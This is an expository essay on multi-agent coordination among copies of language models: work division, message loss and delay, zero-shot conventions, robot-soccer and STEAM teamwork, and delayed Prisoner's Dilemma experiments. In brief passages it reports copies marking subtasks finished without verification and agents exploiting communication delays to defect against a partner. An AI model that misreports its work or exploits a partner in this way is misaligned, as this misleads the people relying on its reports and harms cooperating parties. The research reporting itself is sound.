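To divide work, copies have to make different choices, but their shared weights make them likely to choose the same things. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how well teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 divide work. Each team received twenty small programming subtasks, each for one function in its own file. In every round, each copy saw the status and owner of every subtask, and could then claim a subtask, edit a file, run the tests or report a subtask as finished.

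Some subtasks depended on earlier ones, which limits what extra copies can contribute. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and s copies work on it, the job can run at most S times as fast as with one copy:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the most parallel version of the job, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent, so the parallel fraction p was 0.9. Five copies could then finish at most 1/(0.1 + 0.18) = 3.6 times as fast as one. In the most serial version, p was 0.2, and five copies could be at most 19% faster than one. Amdahl's law assumes that coordination takes no time, so a team that falls short of the limit is losing time to something other than the serial subtasks.

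In the first experiment, a program assigned the subtasks before the start. In the second, the copies chose their own. The medians over all runs were:

| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one copy | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Slowest copy's lag behind the average | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

The typical self-organized team was therefore slower than a single copy working alone. It also sent more messages than a team with assigned work and had more idle rounds, in which copies talked but finished nothing. Larger teams used more tokens without working any faster.

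Mieczkowski and colleagues found three kinds of conflict in these teams. Copies wrote to the same file in the same round, despite a lock on each file. They replaced files that a teammate had written earlier. They also started subtasks whose prerequisites were unfinished. In one run, three copies of Gemini claimed the same subtask in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to use three.

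That collision happens because all copies act at the same time and see each other's claims only when the next round begins. Even this "perfect" channel, which loses nothing, delivers every claim one round late, so the copies act on stale information. *AgentsNet* has the same built-in delay. Adding one round of latency to such a system doubles the existing delay, so the right baseline is the original one-round delay, not instant delivery.

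Handling claims one at a time prevents this kind of duplication. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built an early prototype in which parallel copies claim tasks through locks in a shared code repository. If two copies try to claim the same task, the repository accepts one claim and the other copy has to pick a different task. The prototype has no coordinating agent and no other way for the copies to send each other messages.

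Self-organized teams did have one advantage, shown in the last row of the table. Faster copies could take over a slow copy's unfinished subtasks instead of waiting for it, as they had to when work was assigned in advance. The same freedom should help when a partition or a crash removes a copy, though Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test that.

The disadvantage of self-organization is probably larger than the table shows. If a team hit the round limit, the researchers repeated the run up to twice and excluded it if it still failed. All 91 repeats were for teams that chose their own work. The copies also reported their own subtasks as finished, and the software did not check those reports against the tests.

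Many of the messages achieved nothing. In one run with Gemini, 45% of the replies did not help the work, such as "Great job Dev1 on completing task-10!" In another run, a copy of Claude sent the same notice 13 rounds in a row to say that it was blocked. If an experimenter drops messages at random in runs like these, nearly half of the lost messages may be unneeded, and the group would look more robust than if it had lost the same number of claims or results.

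### Larger groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with larger groups that had more freedom. In the first, 45 copies with the same prompt searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each copy had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum. The copies reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, independent copies each searched a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned.

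With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent copies found 21. These totals greatly overstate the group's advantage, because the group used 27 million tokens while the independent copies used 6.5 million, and about half of the group's finds were in places where the independent copies had not been told to look. Within the shared search area, the group found about five flaws per million tokens and the independent copies about three, rates that Anthropic calls comparable.

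The copies in the group had no assigned roles, but they built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. The group and the independent copies found only 12 flaws in common. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to identical copies that are free to organize themselves. But it does not isolate the effect of the forum, since the independent copies also had a smaller search area and token budget. The same 45 copies with the forum switched off would have been a better comparison.

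When copies search for flaws, one copy's miss does not damage another's work. Anthropic's second experiment removed this advantage by asking groups of 10 to 80 copies to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The copies again had a forum, and this time they also had a shared code repository. Some groups got only a general instruction to form teams, some got prescribed roles, and some got a chief executive who assigned the work. The three prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad.

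Even so, the groups coordinated differently depending on the model. Anthropic tracked pull requests, which are proposed changes that enter the shared code only when someone merges them. It also measured how much of the code in a typical copy's files came from other copies.

- Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 copies, the Opus 4.6 group opened 980 pull requests and closed only a small share of them. The changes often conflicted, and the copies then abandoned them.
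- Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each kept to its own files and hardly touched anyone else's.
- Copies of Sonnet 5 shared files and still merged most of their changes.

I expect a bad channel to affect these groups very differently. Copies that keep to their own files need few messages once they have divided up the project, so a partition in the sixth hour might do them little harm. The Sonnet 5 groups are more vulnerable because their copies keep changing code that other copies depend on. Robustness to message loss may therefore be a better measure of how a group divides its work than of how well it communicates. No one has yet tested this on these groups.

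Starting all copies at once also causes trouble. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 copies each created a branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". Shared naming habits help when copies have to guess each other's choices without messages, but here they caused collisions even though a forum was available.

*AgentsNet* examines in more detail how groups settle on a strategy. Besides agreeing on a value, its groups had to elect one leader, form pairs, choose a minimal set of coordinators with at least one at an end of every link, and sort themselves into teams with no two neighbors on the same team. The number of message rounds was fixed. Grötschla and colleagues read the transcripts and found two recurring problems. Some groups agreed on a plan too late to carry it out in the remaining rounds. In others, a copy assumed a strategy in its private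 reasoning and followed it to the end without telling its neighbors.

A delay would make the first problem worse by using up rounds, which the group is already short of. It would hardly affect the second, because the copies never send the messages in the first place.

Copies also seem to find it easier to agree than to make different choices. The five models that almost always agreed on a value solved between 5% and 62% of the team-sorting tasks. They elected a leader in at least 86% of runs, even though that requires one copy to act differently from the rest, so the difficulty seems to be getting many different choices right at once. The models date from early 2025, so their exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell steadily as the researchers increased the group size, and was close to zero with 100 copies.

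### The loss to subtract

Neither of Anthropic's group experiments showed how much the messages contributed. Two coding benchmarks test this more directly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two copies a different feature to add to the same software. Messages arrived at once and appeared in the other copy's next prompt. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 copies succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single copy adding both features. Pairs that could exchange messages made fewer conflicting edits than pairs that could not, but they did not succeed more often.

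If an experimenter injected packet loss into that system and measured only success, the pairs would appear robust to any loss rate, including 100%, because the messages had not been helping them succeed.

The gap persists with newer models. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs of agents with separate requests that affect the same code. When the two requests called for incompatible edits to the same lines, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that knew both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases. Two copies working in parallel, unaware of each other, did so in 16%. When the requests only had to fit together at a shared interface, the figures were 86% and 57%. Giving the copies a message channel closed only a small part of the gap. They usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages late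 or never, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. When the copies took turns, so the second could see the first's finished code, they succeeded in about half the cases.

Some tasks leave a group no choice but to communicate. In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies each receive half of the information in a puzzle, and neither half is enough to solve it. The researchers compare their score with that of one copy that has all the information, and call the difference the collaboration tax:

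tax = score of one fully informed copy − score of two copies with half each

In a test of 11 models on 32 puzzles, with 50 runs for each combination, the weakest models lost about half of their score when each puzzle was split between two copies, and stronger models lost less. Copies stated facts that neither half contained, did not ask for what they lacked, did not combine the two halves before answering, or accepted an answer without checking it. A prompt that warned against all four mistakes recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the loss, so the loss depends on the prompt as well as on the model.

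Anthropic found a similar loss in groups of four copies that had to choose between two options. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among the copies. A single copy with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, but groups of Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%.

A degraded-channel experiment has to subtract this tax before it attributes anything to the channel. Write S for the success rate of one copy that does the whole job, P for the group's rate over a perfect channel, and D for its rate over the degraded one. Then

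S − D = (S − P) + (P − D)

The first bracket is the collaboration tax, and only the second is the effect of the impairment. The comparison that Hu and colleagues describe, with and without a channel, also limits how large that effect can be. If N is the group's rate with no channel, delaying or losing messages can lower the rate by roughly P − N at most. Corrupting messages can lower it further, since a false message may be worse than none.

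Suppose, with invented numbers, that one copy succeeds in 80% of runs, a group with a perfect channel in 50%, a group with a lossy channel in 46%, and a group with no channel in 42%. The group with the lossy channel is 34 points worse than the single copy, but 30 of those points are the collaboration tax, which is present even with a perfect channel. The lossy channel accounts for the other 4 points, which are half of the 8-point benefit that a perfect channel provides over no channel.

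## Dividing work with few or no messages

If the channel fails before the first message and stays down for the whole task, each copy has only its weights and its prompt, including any rule its developer wrote there. How well the group does then depends mostly on whether the task rewards the copies for making the same choice or different ones. Shared habits help when two copies have to meet at one of several places, but hurt when they have to search different places.

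### Why identical copies collide

In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that identical deterministic processes in a symmetric network cannot elect a leader, meaning they cannot reach a state in which exactly one of them is in charge. A deterministic process always does the same thing given the same state and messages. In a symmetric network, the links look the same from every process's position.

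All processes start in the same state. If they are in the same state at the start of a round, they send the same messages. Because the network is symmetric, they also receive the same messages, and so move to the same new state. They therefore remain identical after every round, and if one declares itself leader, all the others do so at the same moment. Even a perfect channel does not help, because each process could have used its own state to predict every message it receives.

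Dividing work is at least as hard as electing a leader, because if the copies could split four tasks among themselves, the one that got task 1 could serve as the leader. Something has to make the copies different first, such as a number in each prompt, a random choice, or a difference in position or timing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and their replies take varying amounts of time, so in practice copies rarely stay identical for long. But when no messages get through, a copy cannot see that another one started earlier, so differences in timing do not help.

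Suppose four copies face four tasks, and each can do one task without hearing from the others. If all of them follow the same deterministic rule, such as taking the first task on the list, they cover one task. If each picks at random with equal chances, all four miss a given task with probability (3/4)⁴, or 0.316, and the expected number of tasks covered is

4 × (1 − 0.316) = 2.73

If four copies each pick one of four tasks independently and uniformly at random, they cover all four tasks in 4! = 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations, or 9.4% of the time. If the developer numbers the copies and tells each to take the task with its number, they cover all four every time.

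Language models tend to pick one task more often than the others, so assuming equal chances overestimates coverage. If each copy picks the first task with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the expected coverage falls to 2.02 tasks and the chance of covering all four falls to 1.7%.

Copies could also number themselves at random. If four copies each draw a number between 1 and 1,000, the probability that all four numbers differ is 99.4%. But the copies have to exchange their numbers before they know who comes first, so this method needs a working channel, unlike numbers that the developer assigns in advance.

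Under a fixed assignment, nobody does task 3 if copy 3 crashes. To prevent this, each copy can do its own task and then continue down the list, returning to the top after task 4. If copy 3 crashes at the start, copy 2 does task 3 in the second step. If no copy crashes, the copies finish all four tasks in the first step and then waste effort repeating them.

### Games against a copy

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested how well copies do when they know they are copies but cannot communicate. They had thirteen models play one-round games and told each player that the other was running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to +1 for the best, with 0 corresponding to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

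Most models scored above 0 in games that reward matching or cooperation, but several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 in a game that rewards different choices. One of these was Gemma 3 12B, which did well when it only had to match its copy. Larger models did not reliably do better.

Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 even when the players had to choose differently. Two copies with no way to tell themselves apart could not do this, because with two options and the same probabilities they would differ at most half the time, which is the equilibrium result and scores 0. However, the experiment addressed the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and GPT-5.6 Luna probably used these numbers to choose. The weaker models had the same numbers but apparently did not use them.

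Groups of four to six copies did worse. When each copy had three options, nearly every model scored below equilibrium in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two commercial models out of these games because of cost, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

Shared habits can also help and harm within a single run. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four copies of GPT-6 Astra received short arithmetic tasks and a place to store results. Their prompts did not mention that the copies shared this storage. Two copies each had half of a calculation and saved their results under the names used in the task text, so each could find the half it lacked. In one run, the other two copies had similar tasks about number sequences and both saved their answer as "eighth_term", so one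 answer overwrote the other.

### Copies of one model and different models

If shared habits help copies match, a copy should coordinate better with another copy than with a different model. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of pair. In the simplest game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a correct guess, loses them 10 for a wrong one, and earns half a point if he doesn't guess.

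The pair can earn 10 points if both take "light on" to mean the same animal, cat or dog, but they lose 10 if they disagree. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, which is the sensible choice for players who have never agreed on a code. Copies could earn more if their shared habits gave them the same code.

Some models did coordinate with their own copies. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for cat, which worked with its copies but failed with models that used the opposite convention. But GPT-5.2 averaged only 4.5 points in 100 games with a copy of itself, slightly less than the safe choice earns, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. In a later test of four models, same-model pairs averaged 4.5 points and mixed pairs 2.9. With five games per pairing, that difference could easily be due to chance.

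Hayler and colleagues also had five models write complete programs for both players. They tested each program with itself, with another program by the same model, and with programs by other models. The averages for three of their nine games were:

| | One program in both roles | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog, one round | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
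| A similar signaling game, ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Passing in a narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

Pairs of programs written by the same model did better than mixed pairs in six of the nine games and equally well in two. They did slightly worse in the tunnel game, where two players coming from opposite ends have to pass a spot with room for only one. The same-model averages are uncertain because they come from only three pairs of programs per model.

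The large drop from the first column to the second shows that copies with the same weights can still settle on different codes. For example, one program pairs "cat" with "on" because it treats each as the first of two options. Another pairs "cat" with "off" because it treats "off" and "on" as 0 and 1. In the one-round game, programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 points with each other and 1.2 with programs written by other models. Abrahamsson and colleagues write that this research shows leading models coordinate well with their own copies, but that is true of only some of the models and games.

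Telling the models that they were playing an identical copy made their play worse. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall in about 75% of cases. After it learned that Bob was a copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. The models acted as if they and their copies shared an obvious code, but they did not use one consistently. This is discouraging for a group of copies that loses its communication channel, because a copy may be a poor judge of what its own copies will do.

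A written rule helped more than shared weights. When Hayler and colleagues added a short guideline to both prompts, telling the players not to rely on arbitrary conventions, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast earned 5 points in every game with their copies, as did every pairing in the four-model test. But in the ten-round game, where the players had time to build up a code, the same guideline reduced the two models' average scores from 83 and 96 points to 50, because they kept giving up points for the safe option.

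### The locker-room agreement

Developers of robot soccer teams faced a similar problem in the 1990s and solved it with much more specific rules. In simulated soccer, each player is a separately running program with its own view of the field. Teammates can run the same code, which makes them copies in the sense used here, although their positions differ.

All 22 players shared one unreliable, low-bandwidth channel. Under the simulator's standard settings in that period, a player could hear one message from each team every 200 milliseconds, and only from players within 50 meters. If several teammates spoke at once, the player missed most of their messages. These limits were part of the game, not faults that an experimenter switched on and off.

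Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, treat soccer as one of a broader class of problems in which agents can sometimes communicate fully but must act on their own in between. A soccer team can synchronize before the game, at half-time and during other breaks. During play, any message may fail to arrive, and a player that waits for one may lose the ball.

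Their solution is a "locker-room agreement", a set of rules every player has before the game starts. It includes several formations, each of which divides the team's work into roles, such as left defender or central midfielder. Each role has an area of the field and a way of playing. Because every player knows all the roles, two players can swap roles, and a teammate can take over an important role if its usual player is out of position.

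The agreement also covers when to change formation, such as switching to a more attacking one if the team is behind with a few minutes left. Every player can observe the score and the time, so they can all switch at once without a message. A trigger based on the ball's position is less reliable, because players see the field from different places. One player may think it has swapped roles with a teammate while the teammate does not, leaving one position with two players and another with none.

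Messages help repair such disagreements. A player's message includes the formation it is using and the time that formation took effect. A teammate that missed the change compares this time with its own record and adopts the newer formation. It can also use the time to recognize and ignore an outdated message that arrives late. Later messages repeat the current state, so losing one usually only delays the correction.

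The copies reviewing twelve files could use a similar agreement. Copy A starts with file 1 and works forward, while copy B starts with file 12 and works backward. Each message lists every file its sender has finished so far, along with the time. Neither copy waits for a reply. If all messages are lost, each copy continues through the list, and the two duplicate work only after they have passed each other.

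Stone and Veloso ran controlled experiments to verify that their team structure and communication method worked. Their team also reached the semifinals of the 29-team RoboCup-97 competition, outscoring its opponents 67 to 9 over six games. An earlier paper, *Task Decomposition and Dynamic Role Assignment for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1998), reports that a team of small physical robots with the same structure won its competition against three other teams. The tournament scores show that the method could support a strong team, but not how much it contributed, because good passing and shooting also win games.

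### When teammates owe each other a message

A locker-room agreement works best for situations its designers expected. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes what can happen in unexpected ones. Tambe's team had built simulated helicopter pilots for military training. Each pilot ran on a separate copy of Soar, a software system for building agents, and followed coordination plans that the developers had written for particular situations.

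In one exercise, the commander ended an attack and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. In a third, two companies accidentally used the same radio channels, which blocked one commander's first message and kept that company from starting. The developers added a new plan after each failure, but new failures kept appearing.

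Tambe replaced these plans with STEAM, a general model of teamwork based on Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions. Cohen and Levesque distinguish ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following signs and signals, from a convoy, where drivers share a goal, which gives them obligations to each other.

According to the theory, a team is jointly committed to a goal if three conditions hold. First, all members mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal. Second, they mutually know that they all want to achieve it. Third, until they mutually know that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, they mutually believe that each member is either still pursuing it or, having privately discovered that one of these is true, working to make the discovery a mutual belief of the team. Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge,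 with believing in place of knowing.

The theory requires this last effort because otherwise a member that has finished or given up would have no reason to speak. The commander could fly home without telling anyone that the attack was over, but the other pilots needed to know. If members always report that a goal is over, silence means that the work is still going on. On a lossy channel, members can't infer this from silence, because the report may have been lost.

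STEAM also applies the theory at the start of a joint task. A leader announces the task, and the team begins only when every member has confirmed. If the confirmations do not arrive in time, the leader repeats the announcement. Repeating the announcement handles a single lost message, like the one that left the helicopter company waiting, but it cannot guarantee mutual belief over an unreliable channel, for the same reason that the two generals can never be certain of a joint attack. Tambe acknowledges this and leaves unreliable channels to future work.

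Reporting everything would overload the channel, so STEAM weighs the cost of each message against its benefit. Let B be the value of ending a joint task in a coordinated way, τ the probability that the teammates do not already know that it is over, C_mt the cost if they carry on without knowing, and C_c the cost of sending a message. Then

expected value of silence = B − τ · C_mt

expected value of sending = B − C_c

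A pilot sends the message if τ · C_mt > C_c. In clear weather, pilots do not announce that they have reached a point on their route, because the others can see it and little harm results if they miss it. They do report an enemy tank, because the harm would be very great if the others had not seen it, even though they probably have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that copy A discovers that a test both copies need is broken. It estimates a 20% chance that B does not know, in which case B would waste 50 minutes. The expected loss is 10 minutes, so a message that takes 2 minutes to write and read is worth sending.

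The formula assumes that the message arrives. If it arrives only with probability q, sending it prevents only that share of the expected loss, and the condition becomes

q · τ · C_mt > C_c

In the example, A should stop sending if q falls below 20%. A team that follows this rule with an accurate estimate of q may stop sending messages as its channel gets worse. An experimenter who compares only how many messages arrive could mistake this silence for additional packet loss.

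STEAM also covers cases in which an agent is not sure that a goal has become impossible. If δ is the probability that it has, and C_n the cost of a false alarm, a pilot reports the end of the task only if

δ · τ · C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) · C_n

If a false alarm would do too much harm, the pilot can instead send a weaker message that the goal is under threat, without ending the task.

Tambe compared three versions of a team of four pilots under six conditions, such as poor visibility or a higher penalty for communicating. Cautious pilots always sent a message, reckless ones sent one only when a mistake would have very serious consequences, and balanced ones used the formula. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions, but the cautious team sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious team's messages slowed the simulation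 below real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position, even under normal conditions.

In a second type of mission, transporting troops by helicopter, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages. When Tambe made the transport helicopters arrive late at the meeting point, the reckless team no longer performed correctly, but the balanced team did. A group with a good plan may therefore seem to hardly need its channel until something unexpected happens, and a channel test that includes only routine tasks will miss this. Tambe varied the agents' assumptions about cost and visibility but did not inject message loss, so his results show the value of choosing messages well, not how well STEAM works over a bad link.

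### Whether language models keep to the rule

The soccer players and helicopter pilots run their rules as program code. When the clock and score meet the condition for a new formation, the code switches to it. STEAM's 283 rules fire in the same way. A language model instead reads its agreement as text, and may misread it, forget it or give something else priority. In the codebase experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, pairs of copies sometimes agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

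Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, tested how well agents follow written rules about communication. Three copies of one model had to defuse a simulated bomb. One could see the bomb but not hear, another had the manual but could communicate only with hand signs, and the third could cut the wires but not see. Copies were told about these limits but still tried to send messages their teammates could not receive. Some had a correct instruction for several turns but kept asking questions instead of acting on it. Even a hint that named the roles and prescribed a procedure did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate.

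Hayler and colleagues' experiments with the guideline show that models can follow a simple rule reliably. But in a game where two players have to cross a fragile bridge without staying on it together for too long, the guideline raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each copy waited for the other to go first. Unlike a rule about what to avoid, a rule such as "copy 1 crosses first" specifies which copy should act.

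Copies also have to check the channel for a message to help them. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, copies of GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs when the prompt included the words "check your workspace again before submitting," and in one of 50 when it didn't. A language-model agent may never open the file that contains its teammate's report, whereas a soccer player's program processes every message it hears.

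Shared triggers require a sense of time, which these agents do not automatically have. An agent in the middle of a long tool call may not notice that it is five o'clock, or that its partner has been silent for twenty minutes. On a long task, the software may also shorten an agent's context to make room for new text, and it could drop the agreement. STEAM's duty to report assumes that agents are usually right when they believe they have finished. If a copy wrongly reports a file as done, a reliable channel spreads the mistake to the whole team.

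Developers can avoid much of this by building the agreement into the software around the model. A program can number the copies, assign the files, track time and insert every new message into the next prompt. The group should then handle a bad channel better, but testing it mainly measures how good the developer's rule is. To learn whether the copies can organize themselves, the experimenter has to leave at least some of these decisions to the models.

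## Delay between two self-interested agents

The soccer players, helicopter pilots and file reviewers all worked for their team, so a late message could confuse them but gave them no reason to work against each other. When each agent pursues its own reward, delay gives it a reason to stop cooperating, because an agent that takes advantage of its partner benefits for longer if the partner's response arrives late. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tests pairs of language-model agents in this situation.

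### A one-minute Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Nishimoto and colleagues had agents play a continuous version, in which they could change their choice every second. Each player earned 3 points per second while both cooperated and 1 while both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points per second and the other earned less than 1.

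A server tracks both agents' choices. When an agent changes its choice, the change reaches the server after a fixed delay, D, and the server then records it and immediately notifies the other agent. The delay therefore postpones both the change itself and the other agent's notification. In the file-reviewing example, a slow link would delay only the notification, since copy A can start on a file without waiting for the network.

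Each trial lasted 60 seconds, divided into one-second steps. At every step, an agent's prompt listed the current choices and scores, any changes of choice in the past 15 seconds, and when the server had recorded those changes. The model then wrote what it thought of the other player's personality, what it expected to happen if it cooperated or defected, and its next choice. The prompt included the delay and an instruction for the agent to maximize its own reward, but no suggestion to exploit the delay.

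Both players ran the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, with the same delay and the same personality settings, so they were copies in the sense used here. Nishimoto and colleagues set agreeableness and neuroticism to 1 and conscientiousness to −1, on scales from −1 to 1. They ran ten trials per condition, with delays of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds, and scored only the last 20 seconds of each trial.

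### What a delay is worth

Suppose both agents are cooperating and A switches to defection. Once the server records this, A earns 5 points per second instead of 3. B learns of the switch at the same moment, but even if B retaliates immediately, its own switch takes another D seconds to reach the server. Until then, A gains

(T − R) · D

where T = 5 is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and R = 3 is the payoff for mutual cooperation. A delay of 5 seconds is therefore worth about 10 points, and a delay of 20 seconds about 40. These figures are calculations from the published payoffs, not measurements. For comparison, an agent earns 180 points if both cooperate for the whole minute.

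Once B retaliates, both agents earn P = 1 point per second, so A loses 2 points per second compared with mutual cooperation. If A decides to defect at second s, it exploits B from second s + D to second s + 2D, and mutual defection can then last until second 60. Even if B never forgives, A comes out ahead when

(T − R) · D > (R − P) · (60 − s − 2D)

With these payoffs, the condition simplifies to s > 60 − 3D. An agent gains by defecting only after second 45 with a 5-second delay, after second 30 with a 10-second delay, and almost from the start with a 20-second delay. If agents responded only to this incentive, cooperation would keep falling as the delay grew.

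People behave roughly this way. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play for 60 seconds at a time, with money at stake. When players could switch at any moment and immediately see the other's choice, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When they could respond only at the end of each of eight equal intervals, it was 25%. In further sessions, the rate fell almost linearly as the intervals grew longer, and with intervals of 15 or 30 seconds players never established cooperation.

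Friedman and Oprea derived a formula that fits these results well. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 10 and the exploited player earns 0, and wrote x for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, y for the payoff from mutual defection and τ for the reaction delay as a fraction of the period. The predicted median rate of mutual cooperation is

1 − √2 · xτ / (10 − y)

If the exploited agent in Nishimoto and colleagues' game earns the usual payoff of 0, the formula predicts 71% mutual cooperation with a 5-second delay, 41% with 10 seconds, 12% with 15 and none with 20.

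The theoretical paper *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) also finds that delay makes cooperation harder. In its model, each of two players has an agent at every location in a network, and an agent that sees a defection sends an alarm to its player's other agents. The longer the alarm takes, the less time remains to punish the defector. If the delay is long enough, full cooperation can become impossible.

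### The U-shaped curve

The language-model agents did not follow this pattern. For both models, mutual cooperation dropped at delays of 5 and 10 seconds but partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other rose and then fell, while mutual defection changed little.

At the 5-second delay, one agent defected and saw no response. It took the silence as forgiveness, concluding that its opponent had shown "patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and chose to defect again. The prompt had stated the delay, so the agent could have realized that retaliation might still be on its way.

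Nishimoto and colleagues explain the curve by combining the incentive to defect with a habit of copying the other player's last move (tit-for-tat). Without delay, an agent expects immediate retaliation and has little to gain from defecting. With a moderate delay, both agents have more incentive to defect, and responses are still fast enough to allow a long chain of exploitation and retaliation. With a long delay, the incentive is even stronger, but responses are so slow that such chains are rarer.

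They tested this explanation with a simple simulation that doesn't use a language model. At each step, an agent copies the opponent's last known move with probability p. Otherwise, it defects with probability αD, which grows with the delay D. With p set to 0.8 or 0.9 and α to 0.1 or 0.2, the averages over 500 trials showed largely the same U-shape.

It is possible to work out roughly what this model does without running it. Assume that both agents start by cooperating, and let q be αD, capped at 1 because it is a probability. A choice takes effect one delay after the agent makes it, so after n full delays each agent defects with probability

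xₙ = p · xₙ₋₁ + (1 − p) · q = q · (1 − pⁿ)

and both cooperate with probability (1 − xₙ)². With p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this gives the following rates of mutual cooperation:

| Delay | Last 20 seconds of a 60-second trial | A very long trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100% | 100% |
| 5 s | 47% | 25% |
| 10 s | 39% | 0% |
| 15 s | 56% | 0% |
| 20 s | 66% | 0% |

The middle column has the U-shape, but the last column does not. In this calculation, cooperation recovers at long delays only because the trial ends before defection has spread. With a 20-second delay, the agents' first choices take effect at second 20 and their responses at second 40. The next responses would take effect at second 60, when the trial is over. With a 5-second delay, there is time for about eleven such rounds.

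The language-model trials had the same length and the same delays, so their recovery could have the same cause. That cause would fit Nishimoto and colleagues' account of retaliatory chains, but it would change the practical conclusion. A 20-second delay might be less harmful than a 10-second delay in a one-minute encounter, but just as harmful or worse over an hour. Trials that last a fixed multiple of the delay, instead of a fixed number of seconds, would distinguish the two explanations.

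The agents' short memory may also have contributed. With a delay of 5 or 10 seconds, an agent that sees its opponent retaliate can still find its own defection in the 15-second history. With a delay of 15 or 20 seconds, the defection has usually dropped out of the history by the time the retaliation arrives, so the agent has less evidence of what provoked it. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), two or three copies of one model repeatedly played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to between 0 and 80 past rounds, and longer histories weakened their intention to cooperate. A history that covers fewer exchanges might therefore make agents more cooperative. Ruling out this effect of memory would require lengthening the history along with the delay.

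The sample is also small, with only ten trials per condition. One trial that ends in 20 seconds of exploitation can lower the average rate of mutual cooperation by up to ten percentage points. The 20 scored seconds of a trial are not independent observations, because each choice depends on earlier ones. Both models showed the same dip and recovery, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but their exact sizes remain uncertain.

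The agents' personality settings also matter. Nishimoto and colleagues observed that these highly agreeable agents often returned to cooperating soon after a defection, which they use to explain the results. Less forgiving agents might stay in mutual defection once it started, so cooperation might not recover at any delay. The main experiment tested only one combination of traits, so its results cannot establish whether the curve holds for others. No one appears to have replicated the experiment yet.

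### Copies with a common goal

The incentive to exploit a delay disappears if both agents want the same thing. Suppose the two players try to maximize their combined score, and the exploited player again earns 0. Their combined score grows by 6 points per second if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. A defection lowers this rate by at least one point per second from the moment it takes effect, and a longer delay in the response only adds to the loss. Two copies that review files for the same user are in this position, unless their developer rewards each for its own output or they compete for something such as a limited computing budget.

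There is also no reason to expect a U-shaped curve for a group of cooperating copies, because they have no cycle of retaliation that a longer delay could interrupt. The results therefore do not support slowing down the group's channel.

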